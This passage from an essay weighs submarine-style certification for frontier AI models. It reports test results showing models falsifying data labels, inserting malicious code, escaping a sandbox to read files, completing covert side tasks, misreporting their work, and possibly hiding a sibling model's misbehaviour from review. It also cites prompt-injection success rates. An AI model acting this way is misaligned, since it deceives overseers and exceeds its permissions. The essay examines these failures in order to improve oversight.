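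The rule also assumes that the test runs are a random sample of real use. Apollo Research gave Astra a simulated research task and counted the runs in which it falsified data labels. With the ordinary prompt, Astra did this in 17 of 10,000 runs. When the prompt explained the harm that inaccurate data would do, it never did so in 20,000 runs. A tester who used only the second prompt would have concluded that the rate was below 1.5 in 10,000, less than a tenth of the rate with the first prompt.

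The British institute found a similar difference in simulated cybersecurity challenges. Astra took malicious actions, such as trying to slip harmful code into other people's software, in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly. Nobody knows in advance how carefully customers will word their instructions. Sampling from real tasks, as OpenAI did, helps with familiar uses but not with new ones.

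Aircraft makers can't run enough tests either. Catastrophic failures are supposed to be so rare that none occurs in the life of an entire aircraft type. Rushby explains how certification can work anyway. The chance of getting through *n* flights without a failure is

*P* = *f* + (1 − *f*)(1 − *q*)^*n*,

where *f* is the probability that the design has no dangerous fault and *q* is the chance of failure on each flight if it has one. If thorough design work justifies setting *f* at 0.9, then *P* never falls below 90 percent, however many flights there are. A regulator can first rely on this for a small fleet over about six months. If nothing goes wrong, those flights are evidence for the next six months with a larger fleet.

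Testers already know that frontier models have faults, so *f* is close to zero and only the second term is left. For a model that fails once in 10,000 uses, that term is almost zero after 100,000 uses.

Most of these failures do little harm, and a certifier can limit how often they happen, as in the claim about the imaginary chat service. A gradual release would also reveal many problems before they reached everyone. For a catastrophic failure, even a rate of one in a billion could be too high, so a developer would have to argue that the model lacks the abilities to cause one or that its safeguards would stop it.

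### Many hazards, some with an attacker

SUBSAFE deals with flooding, and seawater pressure at a given depth is the same on every dive. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to cover four kinds of risk from AI: deliberate misuse, unintended behavior, theft of models or data, and social effects such as addiction. Unlike flooding, misuse and theft involve people who look for weaknesses and try again when an attack fails.

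The security company Gray Swan tested Astra with 1,810 attacks that hide instructions in material an AI agent reads, such as a web page. According to OpenAI, at least one attack succeeded within 15 attempts in an estimated 8.5 percent of cases, compared with 27 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, that chance would be about 0.6 percent, and an attacker would have about a 45 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. The true figure could be much lower, because real attempts are not independent and some scenarios may resist every attack. But skilled attackers learn from their failures, which would raise it.

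Submarines also have many hazards, and the Navy kept certification manageable by limiting SUBSAFE to one of them. An AI certifier could do the same, with separate certificates for chemical weapons, cyberattacks and so on, but the certification boundary would be hard to draw. A submarine's seawater pipes are separate from its sonar, so a yard can repair one without touching the other. A model uses the same weights to write poetry and to answer questions about nerve gas, so changing them to reduce one risk may affect others.

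New models often do better than earlier ones on some safety tests and worse on others. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was its most robust model yet on an outside test of hidden instructions, but the model also responded badly to simple harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. Astra received fewer flags overall than GPT-5.6 Sol, but more for searching for passwords and other credentials. Separate certificates for each hazard could still work if the developer repeated all the tests after each change to the weights.

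### Ten weeks between models

A shipyard takes about five years to build a submarine, and the Navy then operates it for decades. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June 2026, Mythos 5.1 on September 1 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9. Mythos 5.1 was Anthropic's newest Mythos model for only 69 days, which is shorter than the three months that the imaginary chat service's test results stayed valid.

Outside testers often have to work on an unfinished model. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.2, METR published observations it had made on September 23, 47 days earlier. They concerned a version that METR elsewhere calls "Model 3 Early", which it considered a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. The observations may well apply to the released model, but a certifier who followed the rule about matching hashes would have to repeat the tests or explain why the differences didn't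 matter.

Speed is less of a problem for AI than it would be for submarines, because a developer can run thousands of tests at once. Interviewing staff, inventing new tests and deciding what an odd result means take longer, because people have to do them. Reviewers can save time by focusing on what has changed since the last model. Mowshowitz thinks this usually leads to good decisions, but for biological weapons he doubts that it would reveal a sudden jump in ability beforehand. A developer could also release models less often, whereas a shipyard can't so easily delay a half-built submarine.

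### What a human signature attests

A welder who signs a form is stating that they followed the procedure for the joint they made. At the leading AI developers, by contrast, AI now writes most of the code and does a growing share of the research, including work behind the developers' safety claims. OpenAI used an older model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, to look for signs that Astra was gaming its tests. Anthropic included Claude's own review of the alignment assessment in its system card for Mythos 5.1.

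People can't redo all the review work that AI does. Anthropic had Claude review 9.2 million transcripts for break-ins, which would have taken a person reading one a minute about 77 years of full-time work. An engineer who signs for that review can't personally vouch that Claude missed nothing, but can state which model did the review, what instructions it had, and how it performed on a sample that people checked.

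A random sample may leave many missed incidents undetected. If people read 300 randomly chosen transcripts that Claude had cleared and found no missed incidents, then by the rule of three, Claude could still have missed incidents in up to 1 percent of all the transcripts it cleared, or about 92,000. Planting known incidents among the transcripts would measure Claude's error rate better, at least for incidents like the planted ones.

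A reviewer from the same family of models may also miss the same problems as the model under review, or deliberately hide that model's misbehavior. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was one of its most capable models at completing covert side tasks undetected. Using another company's model as a second reviewer would reduce both risks, although models trained on similar data may still make similar mistakes.

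A human check is not always more reliable than an AI one. peralice skimmed transcripts in which an AI grader had accused Fable 5.2 of cheating, and at first concluded that the grader was faulty because the model's explanations sounded honest. A closer look showed that Fable had misreported the numbers in its own code and the grader was right. Someone signing off after that first review would have sincerely certified a wrong conclusion. To be useful, a signature on AI-produced evidence should therefore come with a record of how closely the signer looked.

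### One navy and competing companies

The Navy owns its submarines, so it pays for delays and bears the loss if a wrong decision sinks one. An AI company that delays a model may lose customers to a competitor, while much of the harm from a bad release falls on people outside the company. If one company adopted SUBSAFE's rules and its competitors did not, it would bear all the losses from delay but get only part of the benefit.

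Certification can work when companies compete. Aircraft makers compete, but they all need certificates, so none can get ahead by skipping the tests. Rushby notes that the U.S. Federal Aviation Administration can order repairs to a whole type of aircraft or ground it, as it did with the Boeing 787 in January 2013 because of battery problems. The private yards that build submarines are also businesses with deadlines, but their only customer won't accept an uncertified boat.

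AI companies are harder to hold to a common rule because people can use a model over the internet from almost anywhere. A certificate that only one country required could push some developers and customers abroad. The European Union's power to restrict access to its market partly reduces this risk, since few large developers would want to lose so many customers.

### Where AI is easier to check

In some respects a model is easier to certify than a submarine. Testing a piece of steel by pulling it apart destroys it, and the result applies to the rest of the batch only if the batch is uniform. A developer can make exact copies of a model, attack some of them or retrain them to misbehave, and still have the original to release. But every copy has the same flaws, so an attack that works on one will work on all of them.

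AI tests take little effort to repeat. Apollo Research ran its labeling task on Astra at least 30,000 times during a three-day testing period, whereas Portsmouth's ultrasound team had tested only 145 of the Thresher's old joints by late November 1962. The computer running the test can also log every step automatically, so keeping a complete record doesn't slow the work as it did at Portsmouth.

Developers can even prove some things about the ordinary software around a model. In formal verification, someone states a property of a program in mathematical terms and writes a proof that the program always has it. The property might be that the program can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. A small, trusted program then checks each step of the proof. This used to take too much work for most software, but models can now write checkable proofs quickly. Anthropic reported that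 Mythos 5.2 had put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into checkable form in 30 hours.

A checked proof covers every input within its limits, so the rule of three doesn't apply to it. Anyone can run the checker, so it doesn't matter whether a person or an AI wrote the proof. That makes proofs especially useful for the software that contains and monitors a model. An outside tester saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in a sandbox, a program meant to isolate it, and read files it should not have been able to reach. A proof of the right property could rule out that kind of flaw.

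Nobody knows how to state "gives no dangerous advice" as a mathematical property of a model's weights, so proofs can't yet replace tests of the model itself. Even for ordinary software, a proof depends on its assumptions. A proof based on the assumption that Claude's cybersecurity tests had no internet connection could have been valid and still not have prevented the four break-ins.
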